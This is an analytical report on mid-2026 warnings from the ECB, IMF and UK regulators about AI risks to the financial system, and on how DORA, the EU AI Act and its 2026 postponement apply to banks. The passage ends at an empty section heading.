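# ECB and IMF warnings on AI, markets and debt, and the limits of EU rules (July 2026)

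## What the officials said, and which authority each speaks for

In late June and early July 2026, officials of the European Central Bank (ECB), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and two British authorities warned that artificial intelligence could harm the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks on banks, lending and trading decisions that software makes with little human direction, and the debt that technology companies are taking on to build data centres. On 6 July Cointelegraph, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrencies, summarised the remarks as a warning that EU regulation was failing to keep pace with AI market and debt risks.

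That summary is partly right. All of the officials saw serious risks in AI, and some doubted that present rules would be enough. But the bluntest remark about slow lawmaking came from a British regulator talking about British regulation. And when an interviewer asked the president of the ECB about public debt, she said she was not concerned as long as governments kept their commitments.

### Who can give orders and who can only advise

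All of these officials work on financial stability, the financial system's ability to keep lending, making payments and trading through a shock. Authorities pursue it at two levels. Microprudential oversight covers the soundness of individual firms, such as whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses or whether its computer systems are secure, while macroprudential oversight covers the financial system as a whole.

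The two can reach different conclusions about the same banks. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said that a cyberattack on a major cloud provider could hit several financial institutions at once, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time might find that each has a reasonable contract with its cloud provider, and miss that they all use the same one.

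Six authorities, or groups of authorities, matter for what follows, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Authority | Main task | What it can order | What it can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Sets interest rates for the euro area and directly supervises the area's largest banks | Those banks to hold more capital or repair weak controls; it can also fine them | EU lawmakers, through opinions on draft laws |
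| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Watches for risk across the EU's whole financial system | Nothing | Authorities and governments, through warnings and recommendations |
| European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), one each for banking, for securities markets, and for insurance and pensions | Draft the detail of EU financial rules and coordinate national supervisors | A few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies; their draft standards bind others only once the European Commission adopts them | National supervisors and firms, through guidelines |
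| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in difficulty | No bank and no regulator, though its loans to governments carry conditions | Governments, central banks and regulators |
| Bank of England | Sets UK interest rates, supervises UK banks and insurers, and watches the UK system as a whole | UK banks and insurers | The UK government and, abroad, other authorities |
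| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulates how UK financial firms and markets behave | The firms it regulates, through rules, fines and bans | The UK government, on changes to the law |

The ECB and the ESRB are easy to confuse because Christine Lagarde heads both. She is president of the ECB and, as its president, also chairs the ESRB, according to the speakers' page of the ESRB's *Tenth annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board*. A warning from Lagarde is backed by the power to give a bank orders only if it comes from the ECB. The two British authorities have no say over EU law because the United Kingdom has left the Union.

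Two EU laws come up often in this subject. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems and models, in finance and other industries. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, requires financial firms to manage the risk that their own or their suppliers' technology will fail or be attacked.

### From Venice to the publications of 7 July

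On 17 June, a week before the other remarks, Lagarde called in Venice for global AI governance modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," she said, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). By then the ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe scenario of an AI-powered cyberattack, and the banks had dealt with most of the weaknesses it exposed. Lagarde still promised to write to their chief executives.

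On 24 June Lagarde gave an interview to the French business newspaper *Les Échos*, which published it on 2 July. *Interview with Les Échos* (Lagarde, 2026) is mostly about interest rates, the digital euro and French politics. Asked whether any risks were getting too little attention, she named AI. She said banks had faced hacking and data theft for a decade, but the new models made the danger much more serious because it was developing so fast, and because the means of defence and the money for them "have yet to be found".

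The interviewers then raised the US government's provisional decision to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. Lagarde replied that Europe was "on the back foot", since whoever can test such tools is better able to guard against their misuse. She asked for an international framework, "because one party's vulnerability ultimately becomes everyone's vulnerability".

Also on 24 June, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the FCA, spoke at an event on AI in financial services organised by the trade association techUK. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) argued that technology was moving much faster than many ways of regulating, and said, "Legislation will never keep up." Rathi concluded that a regulator should rely more on supervision and on powers it already has, sometimes before the law catches up. Rathi returned to the subject on 2 July.

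The ESRB issued a formal warning about AI and cyberattacks on 25 June but did not publish it until 7 July. Between those dates, the ECB hosted its annual gathering of central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. On 28 June, the eve of the gathering, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks, published a list of pressure points in the world economy. The list included strained public finances and the question of whether the AI boom would last.

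The Sintra forum ran from 29 June to 1 July. The ECB (2026) programme lists a panel on AI and financial stability, chaired by Schnabel. Its members included Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, and Tobias Adrian, director of the IMF's monetary and capital markets department.

Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, her speech of 30 June, that cyberattacks were the most immediate concern, but she spoke at greater length about AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little human direction. British financial rules are meant to apply to a trade or payment whatever technology a firm uses to make it. Breeden wanted authorities to keep asking whether that approach is still sufficient. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything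 an agent does. She also suggested some possible safeguards for markets in which such agents trade.

Adrian (2026) spent much of *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, also of 30 June, on lending. Banks told the IMF that generative AI was helping their loan officers work through information, and over time the software could make more of the decisions. Adrian saw two difficulties. Nobody knows how such systems will perform in a credit downturn, when defaults rise and borrowers start to behave differently. Many of the systems are also hard to explain, so neither the bank nor its supervisor may be able to tell why an applicant was turned down. "They are a little bit black box," he told the panel. Reuters quoted the remark the next day in *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

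Adrian also spoke to Bloomberg about AI borrowing on the day of the panel. ChannelNews quotes him from Sintra as worrying most that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors". Leverage is the use of borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. He was calmer in his prepared speech, where he described the big technology firms' debt as manageable as long as their profits hold.

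The forum made no decisions. It ended in "a shared unease", according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026).

On 7 July, the day after Cointelegraph's summary, the ESRB published a warning about frontier AI models, the most capable models at any given time. It disclosed that its General Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The Bank of England published its half-yearly review of risks the same day. It repeated its earlier concerns about share prices, public debt and private credit (loans that funds and other non-bank lenders make directly, outside public markets) and added new ones about AI, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat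 to financial stability* (2026).

On the same day, the ECB told Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Euronews' *EZB mahnt Banken zu besserem Schutz vor KI-Cyberangriffen* (2026). The ECB inspects these banks and can penalise them. The ESRB, which has the same chair but different powers, responded to the same threat by "urging" financial institutions to strengthen their defences and "encouraging" authorities to take the risk into account, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The ESAs welcomed the ESRB's warning, which added support but no legal force.

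### Where the summary fits the remarks and where it does not

The word "debt" can mislead here because it covers both private and public borrowing. Adrian was troubled by the private debt that technology companies, most of them American, take on to pay for chips and data centres. When *Les Échos* asked Lagarde about public debt, which is what governments owe, she put the euro area's total at around 88% of GDP. She conceded that this was over the prescribed limits and that some countries needed to correct their course, but said of the euro area as a whole, "So no, I am not concerned, provided that commitments are honoured."

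She was less relaxed about private borrowing. In Venice she had noted that seven companies made up almost a third of the US stock market and that their debts had grown, and added that "history advises caution", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Lagarde says that if optimism about AI wanes...* The BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) also treats public debt and the AI boom separately, and links record public debt to hedge funds that trade with a lot of borrowed money.

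Lagarde also told *Les Échos* that the financial sector was robust, with well-capitalised banks and "no known risk of significant financial instability". This seems at odds with the warning about severe cyber risk that a board she chairs issued the next day. The difference is partly explained by the interviewers' question, which was whether higher interest rates would slow the economy too much. She was describing the condition of the banks at that moment, and a bank can be financially healthy and still be vulnerable to a future attack. But given this remark, her statements over these two weeks can't be read as announcing a coming crisis.

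Of the four officials, only Rathi said outright that the law cannot keep up. Breeden asked whether existing frameworks suffice, and Adrian asked whether existing tools suit markets in which AI trades faster and more widely. On lending, Adrian said that regulators had already begun to issue guidance but that the real test would come in a downturn, which makes the guidance untested rather than late.

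He also said at Sintra that the task for policymakers was "not to slow innovation". A day later he told the news service MNI that rules designed only around the worst outcomes could stifle productivity gains, Pinol reports in *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*.

The stronger language about officials falling behind comes from journalists. Reuters wrote that many speakers feared finance officials had "few if any tools" to stop AI from disrupting finance, without attributing this fear to any particular speaker. ChannelNews opened with the danger that events might "move faster than regulators can respond", but none of the officials it quotes says so. Both reports give a fair impression of the mood but are not evidence about a particular EU rule.

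The officials' remarks give the least support to the word "EU" in "the limits of EU rules". None of the four speeches and interviews from 24 to 30 June mentions the AI Act or DORA. Lagarde described Europe as behind in access to the strongest models and, at Sintra, in AI investment. In Venice, she described its regulation as "sound".

Rathi had criticised the AI Act by name in December 2025, but for nearly the opposite fault. Gerace (2025) reported in *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says* that the FCA's complaint then was that the EU had moved too early. Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) reported that Rathi took the EU's decision to pause parts of the Act as proof that detailed rules soon go out of date. The two complaints are compatible, since a detailed law that arrives early can end up as far behind the technology as one that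 arrives late. However, the remedy for arriving late is faster lawmaking, while Rathi's earlier complaint points to less detailed lawmaking.

Rathi was also defending the UK's choice not to have AI-specific rules for financial firms. A parliamentary committee has warned that holding back could seriously harm consumers and the financial system, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*.

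A December 2025 report, published before any of these remarks, better supports the claim about EU rules. In *AI and systemic risk* (2025), the ESRB's scientific advisers proposed changes to several parts of financial regulation because of AI. The proposals include new settings for the capital and ready cash that firms must hold, stronger circuit breakers (the mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too violently), and amendments to the law on insider trading and market abuse. The advisers do not make EU policy, and the ESRB cannot give orders, but they named the rules they would change, which none of the officials did that summer. Readers can work out where EU regulation falls short from reports like this one and from the laws themselves.

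## Why financial rules take longer than AI development

DORA took 52 months from the European Commission's proposal to the day financial firms had to comply. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as judging whether someone should get a loan, will have taken about 80 months if the current deadline holds. The EU postponed that deadline by 16 months in the summer of 2026, in the same weeks as the warnings from Sintra.

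### How an EU law becomes binding

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend it. Both must approve the same text, and each can spend a year or more settling its own position before they negotiate. Once they agree, their presidents sign the law, and it enters into force some days after the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

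Even then, a bank may not have to comply yet, because most big laws have a later date of application. The interval gives firms time to prepare and specialists time to write technical standards, which turn a general duty into detailed requirements that a firm can check itself against. For DORA, the ESAs drafted the standards and the Commission adopted them. For the AI Act, Europe's standardisation organisations are responsible for writing them, as they are for products such as machinery. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law.

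The Commission proposed DORA in September 2020. Parliament and the Council signed it in December 2022, and it has applied since January 2025. Lawmaking took about 27 months, and the EU then deliberately gave firms about 25 months to prepare.

The AI Act took longer to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some practices became illegal in February 2025, but the high-risk duties were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI models that the Commission's draft had lacked.

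### The postponement of 2026

On 19 November 2025, before the Act's high-risk duties had begun, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the day before Lagarde praised Europe's "sound regulations" in Venice. The Council approved the text on 29 June, as the Sintra forum opened, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July.

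The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It has two new dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk. Credit assessment is one of these uses, according to the National Law Review, along with employment, education and law enforcement.
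- 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device.

Lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Companies therefore faced a heavier burden than expected, and lawmakers judged the costs too high to justify keeping the original date. The law was ready in 2024, and the delay came from the work of putting it into practice, not from AI improving too quickly.

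The delay also lets more systems escape the duties. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and that cut-off has moved with the deadline. A lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep it after 2 December without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The effect will depend on how often lenders rebuild their models and what regulators count as a significant change. A lender that replaces its model every year or two will soon lose the exemption.

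The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, and the text supports this. The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal.

### Seven doublings or thirteen

In her Sintra speech, Breeden gave figures from METR, a research group that tests AI models, on how quickly AI is improving. METR measures the length of a software task by the time it would take a skilled person. In 2019, the length of task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 it was doubling about every four. Breeden suspected that the pace had quickened again in spring 2026, because of major advances in models that find security flaws.

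Over DORA's 52 months, the length of task that AI can manage would double about 7 times at the seven-month pace and 13 times at the four-month pace. Suppose that an AI system could manage a one-minute task when the Commission proposed DORA. By the time firms had to comply, its successors could manage a task of nearly three hours at the slower pace, or about 137 hours (more than three working weeks) at the faster pace. Neither pace held for the whole period, so on Breeden's figures the actual increase was somewhere between the two.

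| Period | Months (approx.) | Doublings at one every seven months | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, proposal to application | 52 | 7 | 13 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, proposal to original deadline | 64 | 9 | 16 |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as credit assessment, proposal to new deadline | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| The postponement, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 1 | 2 |

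The comparison illustrates how much AI can change before a law takes effect, but it does not measure financial risk. An AI system that can do three weeks of programming does not endanger a bank that uses it to summarise documents. The danger depends on which decisions a firm hands over to AI, how much money is involved, what checks remain, and how many other firms rely on the same system. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

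A rule does not go out of date every time AI improves. The Commission drafted DORA before chatbots were in common use, but a bank's duty under it to keep its systems running still applies when an attacker uses AI. The bank may have to spend more to comply, but lawmakers do not have to rewrite the law. Slow lawmaking does harm when a rule depends on a fact about the technology that has since changed.

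### Two different complaints about the rules

Rathi complained that legislation will never keep up, but he said some areas would still need detailed rules. In others, he said, "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore." In those areas, he wanted the FCA to gather better information and work with firms to spot new risks. The FCA is exploring the use of AI agents to monitor wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day.

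His example of a regulator acting before a new law arrives was "buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers spread a payment over several instalments. It took about six years to come under the FCA's regulation, but "we did not wait six years to intervene", he said. Six years is about 20 months longer than DORA took, so slow lawmaking isn't peculiar to the EU.

A regulator can act ahead of new law only if an existing law gives it the power to do so. Rathi expects the FCA to make regular use of powers over whole markets that it has so far kept for exceptional cases. He named the Enterprise Act and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, both passed by Parliament, as sources of these powers. The EU could adopt his approach only in part. The ECB could follow it with the large banks it supervises, but the ESRB and, in most cases, the ESAs have no such powers over firms.

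Breeden's remark about autonomous agents suggests that technology-neutral rules like Britain's assume a person is behind each decision. Such rules ought to be durable because they apply whatever tools a firm uses, but that assumption may not hold when agents act on their own.

Payments show the difficulty. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to keep the fridge full, and over a month the agent makes 15 purchases from six shops, one of them a mistake. It is unclear whether the customer authorised that purchase or who should bear the loss. Breeden listed consent to multiple transactions and liability for errors among the biggest open issues. A faster legislature would still have faced these issues if it had made the same assumption about people. The change from software that advises to software that acts could undermine a payment rule that a dozen doublings had not affected.

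EU lawmakers have so far paid little attention to AI agents. The 2026 amendment includes a list of codes for organisations that want to certify AI systems, and "agentic AI" appears only in the last one, a catch-all for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The list is minor and administrative, and it doesn't exempt agents from the Act. But Parliament and the Council were putting agents in this catch-all category in the same month that a deputy governor of the Bank of England devoted much of a speech to them.

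### What regulators can do in weeks or months

A supervisor can act quickly by writing to the firms it oversees, because a letter creates no new law. The supervisor uses it to explain how it expects firms to meet their existing duties, and can follow up with inspections and, if necessary, orders. The ECB wrote to its banks in July. In Britain, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May with practical steps against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Breeden admitted that new models had surprised the authorities that spring, and the statement followed within months.

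Regulators can also test products together with the firms that make them. In the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, firms can try out AI systems on real-world data, with help from partners such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Its AI Lab lets them experiment with payments and online shopping. The regulator sees new products early, and the firms find out what it is likely to object to. Rathi argued that the people building these systems best understand many of the obstacles, so a regulator can't design its approach first and consult later. However, a regulator that learns mostly from firms may come to see the dangers as they do.

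The EU has sandboxes too. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission's AI Office set up one for the whole Union, but it will cover only systems that the AI Office supervises. The amendment leaves most AI that banks provide as part of their financial services to other authorities, so a bank with a new credit model would normally need a national sandbox.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, is the main source of cross-border guidance, but its decisions are not binding. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft of 12 recommended practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes banks as making rapid progress with AI in fraud detection, document handling and credit risk, but as more cautious about using it for core financial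 decisions, partly because the systems are hard to explain.

Four of the practices deal with how a firm is run. For example, the board should set the overall approach to AI, and everyone should know who is responsible for what. Six more cover the life of an individual system, from the choice of model and data to testing and human oversight. The remaining two cover cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers.

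The practice on explainability bears directly on Adrian's worry about "black box" lending. A firm should understand how far it can explain each type of AI. Where appropriate and feasible, it should choose a more explainable system or add other controls to make up for what it can't explain. This gives banks a lot of discretion. For example, a bank could keep an opaque credit model, have staff review a sample of the refusals, and reasonably claim to be following the advice.

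The FSB kept the practices loose intentionally. It called them a "menu", said they were not an international standard, and advised firms to apply them in proportion to their size and the risks involved. It added that following them does not exempt anyone from local law. In July GFMA (2026), an international trade association for banks and other financial firms, urged the FSB to keep to broad principles that suit any technology and to avoid prescriptive requirements.

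The final version, still with 12 practices, came out in mid-October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). That was about four months after the draft, or one doubling at the faster of Breeden's two rates. Financial firms therefore had international advice on testing, data and human oversight more than a year before the AI Act's duties on the same subjects were due to apply to credit assessment.

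The FSB issued its guidance quickly, but the guidance was incomplete. The law firm Orrick noted in June that the FSB had not designed the practices to address the risks of frontier models, which most worried the ESRB and the ECB that month (*Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). Guidance can therefore lag behind AI development even when it doesn't need a legislature's approval.

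### How much of the delay the EU could avoid

The postponement suggests that EU institutions can move quickly. They passed it in eight months, less than a third of the time they had needed to agree on DORA, although changing a few dates is much easier than writing a new law and the approaching deadline added pressure. They used that speed to delay the duties, when they could have kept the original date for the uses they thought most dangerous, or issued interim guidance and asked companies to do their best. At least 16 of the AI Act's 80 months are therefore the result of a political decision, not the pace of AI.

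The decision was defensible. If the duties had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and some countries would have had no regulator to tell them. A slow process with a long run-up gives firms legal certainty, because they know what the rule is before they spend money on complying. But the way the EU handled the delay reduced some of that certainty. A lender that had prepared for August 2026 had good reason to expect a change by June, but the change did not become law until the last week of July.

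Cost is the other main argument for delay. A lender that has to test and document its credit model must pay for the work, while a competitor that lends only in Britain does not have to meet the same requirement. Rathi said openly that he wanted Britain to be where AI companies expand. The EU's lawmakers relied on consultations in which businesses asked for relief. Those businesses know their own costs best, but they also gain from delay. Delay harms people who could have repaid a loan if a faulty system turns them down.

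Other rules apply in the meantime. Banks that use AI must still hold enough capital, obey consumer law and, under DORA, keep control of their technology. Britain has chosen to rely on general rules like these. In June 2024 Rathi said that the governance of AI should follow the FCA's existing framework, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their retail customers (Dojan, 2024, *FCA not looking to 'put brakes' on technology and AI innovation*). So borrowers still have some protection while the AI Act is delayed, although the delay leaves a gap. Showing that this gap is dangerous requires identifying a harm that the general rules miss.

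Voluntary guidance fills such a gap only to the extent that someone presses banks to follow it. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, says the firm expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors. If so, a bank that ignores them may have to explain why at its next inspection. The guidance gives customers less help. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a bank's AI system refuses a loan to someone who could have repaid it, because of an error in data that nobody at the bank had checked. The FSB recommends accurate data and human oversight, but ignoring that advice does not by itself break the law. The applicant would need a claim under another law, such as the rules on consumer credit or personal data. The AI Act's requirements on data and oversight would not apply to the bank's system until December 2027, and they might not apply even then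 if the bank left the design unchanged.

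## What the AI Act covers in finance and what it leaves out

In finance, the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027 will apply only to judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing a person's life or health insurance. Another part of the AI Act already applies to the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and it covers cyberattacks, one of the dangers to banks. The Act has almost no bearing on the other concerns officials raised at Sintra, such as trading by AI agents and the debt that finances data centres.

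### The two financial uses on the high-risk list

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI by the harm it could do to people. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to steer them into a seriously harmful decision. It permits high-risk systems but attaches many duties to them. For chatbots and AI-generated images, it mainly requires disclosure that they are AI. For most other AI systems, the only duty is a mild one to support the AI skills of the staff who use them.

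Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI, which range from border control to marking exams. The two financial uses are in point 5, on access to essential services. The first is evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies) or giving them a credit score. The second is assessing risk and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance.

Most of what banks do with AI is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), a resolution without legal force, describes the majority of uses as attempts to streamline back-office work. Credit assessment is on the list, and the resolution adds that using AI for it is already common and growing.

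The high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on the high-risk list, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). According to *High risk AI in financial services*, by the law firm William Fry, the draft exempts a system if its main purpose is to detect fraud. Anti-money-laundering software is normally exempt too, unless the bank also intends it to help assess creditworthiness. Insurers have no such exception, so a system that prices health cover is high-risk even if it also detects dishonest applicants. The list does not cover systems that only handle claims or design products, or those that price car and home insurance.

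The line between ordinary statistics and AI is harder to draw. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions or decisions. Many banks score applicants with logistic regression, which is much older than modern AI and gives each fact about an applicant a fixed weight. For example, a missed payment might halve the estimated odds of repayment, whoever the applicant is. An employee can therefore work out by hand why a score is low.

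In an opinion of 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to take such models out of the high-risk class when banks use them on their own. It argued that they lack the "black-box" characteristics that justify the strict duties, and that supervisors already examine them closely. The argument is good on opacity but weaker on fairness, because a formula that marks down everyone from a poor district may discriminate even though it is easy to explain. The preamble to the July amendment doesn't mention the request, so banks with simple models have to look for an answer in the Commission's guidelines.

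### What a bank will have to do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

As provider, the bank must manage the system's risks throughout its life and train it on data that represent the people it will score. It must check those data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to log its operation and let staff oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The bank then assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the system in an EU database.

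As deployer, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or assist the decision. Before using the system, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Private firms have this duty only for credit and insurance decisions about individuals or when they provide public services. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* treats the assessment as one of the main duties of deployers. The bank has to describe who will be affected, how the system could harm them and what it will do if that happens, but it doesn't have to consider how many other banks use the same system.

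If a bank complies with existing financial rules on internal governance, the AI Act treats most of its quality-management duty as fulfilled. The bank still needs the risk management required by the Act, a plan for monitoring the AI system after launch, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. When a bank deploys an AI system, its duty to monitor that system also counts as fulfilled if it follows the governance rules, and it can store the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires. The European Central Bank welcomed this approach because it spares banks double reporting.

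Most of the remaining duties protect applicants: representative data, bias checks, human oversight and the rights assessment. Banking law protects applicants less because its main aim is to keep the bank solvent, and a lender can make good profits with a model that wrongly rejects a small group of reliable borrowers.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the ESA responsible for banking, compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025). Four days later the European Parliament expressed concern about overlaps between the two sets of rules and a lack of guidance on them. These findings are compatible, because a bank may be able to satisfy both sets of rules at once and still have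 to prove it to different authorities with different paperwork.

### Why financial supervisors enforce this part

National financial supervisors will enforce the high-risk duties on banks and insurers. Their role covers any high-risk system that a financial institution provides or uses in direct connection with its financial services, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The reason given in the Act's preamble is consistency, since these supervisors already apply financial law to the same firms. Hiring staff is not a financial service, so a different authority would normally check a bank's AI for screening job applicants. A government may also give the whole task to another authority if it ensures coordination.

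Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, now checks whether banks use the banned practices and whether they tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, according to banking.vision's *High risk AI in banking*.

The ECB does not enforce the AI Act, even at the large banks it supervises, and does not have to apply it when inspecting them. In its March opinion, it described its mandate as limited to the safety and soundness of banks. It also warned that banking supervisors in general "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act, because their mandate and priorities are different.

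The split is awkward for the "internal models" that large banks may use to estimate how many borrowers will default, and hence how much capital they need. The Act's preamble excludes these models from the high-risk class. But banking law also requires a bank to use the same ratings when it approves loans, so that it has a reason to get them right. This ties the capital model closely to the credit-scoring model, which is high-risk. The ECB assesses the capital model and a national authority assesses the credit-scoring model, and they will probably do so at different times.

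A bank could then receive conflicting instructions. For example, applicants' postcodes might help predict default. The ECB could object if the bank dropped them, because the bank's estimates of future losses would get worse, while the national authority could object if the bank kept them, because postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin. The ECB conceded that better exchange of information would not entirely resolve such conflicts.

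The ECB asked lawmakers for a clear legal basis to share what it knows with the national authorities, but Article 74 still doesn't contain one. The version in force since 27 July 2026 requires national authorities to report anything of interest to the ECB without delay, with no matching provision for the ECB to share information with them. It has only a general instruction to governments to help the various authorities coordinate.

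### One bank, four activities

The limits of the high-risk list are easiest to see in a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, check applications for fraud and trade government bonds. The bank also lends to a company building a data centre.

| What the bank does | Position under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person who wants to borrow €5,000 | High-risk from 2 December 2027 | Annex III, point 5(b), covers the creditworthiness of individuals |
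| Checks loan applications for fraud | Not high-risk | Point 5(b) excepts the detection of financial fraud |
| Trades government bonds | Not high-risk | Annex III has no entry for trading, which EU trading law governs |
| Lends €500 million to build a data centre | Not high-risk, even if AI assesses the borrower | The borrower is a company, and the loan itself is not an AI system |

If a fraud detector's flags also lower an applicant's credit score, the bank will find it harder to argue that the detector has nothing to do with creditworthiness. Scoring a plumbing company does not count as high-risk, but scoring a self-employed plumber who borrows for the business probably does, because the plumber is a natural person.

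The Act's strictest duties apply to a €5,000 loan to an individual but not to a €500 million loan to a data-centre developer. This fits the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a faulty system refuses someone a loan, that person may be unable to buy a car or leave a bad flat, and has little power to argue with the bank. A data-centre developer has lawyers and can turn to other lenders. If the developer defaults, this first harms the bank and its investors, and rules on lenders are meant to limit that harm.

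The Act also deals with each system separately. If 20 banks bought the same credit-scoring system, and it underestimated how many construction workers would lose their jobs in a recession, all 20 would lend too much to those workers and take losses together when a recession came. This could happen even if every bank had complied with the Act, documented the system, found no bias in it and trained staff to oversee it.

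Economists call this a common exposure. It is one of five sources of systemic risk listed by the ESRB's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. The others are close connections between firms, services with no substitute, heavy borrowing, and promises to pay out cash faster than a firm can raise it. Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that rules focused on individuals are, "by definition", insufficient for most of these, but they did see indirect benefits. If a law keeps AI out of the riskiest activities, fewer firms will depend on the same systems, and limits on what AI may do can discourage people from trusting it too much.

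Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within an area already on the list and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Bond trading is unlikely to meet either condition. Parliament and the Council would almost certainly have to amend the Act to add it on financial stability grounds.

### Duties on the makers of the most powerful models

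The Act also affects finance through its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. These rules apply regardless of what a bank does with AI. Article 51 classifies the most capable of these models as models "with systemic risk".

A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The European Commission estimated that training on this scale costs tens of millions, which only a handful of companies were spending. The threshold is 100 times the 10^23 operations that the Commission's *General FAQ* gives as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

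The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its importance to finance. A fairly small model could fall below the threshold even if half of Europe's investment funds relied on it. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A specialist trading model might never have that many, and might be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

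Article 55 sets out what the providers of these models must do. They have to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce any systemic risks it could cause in the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties also apply to models that anyone can download. They are broad enough to help banks a good deal if a threat to the financial system counts as a systemic risk.

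### When a financial crisis counts as a "systemic risk"

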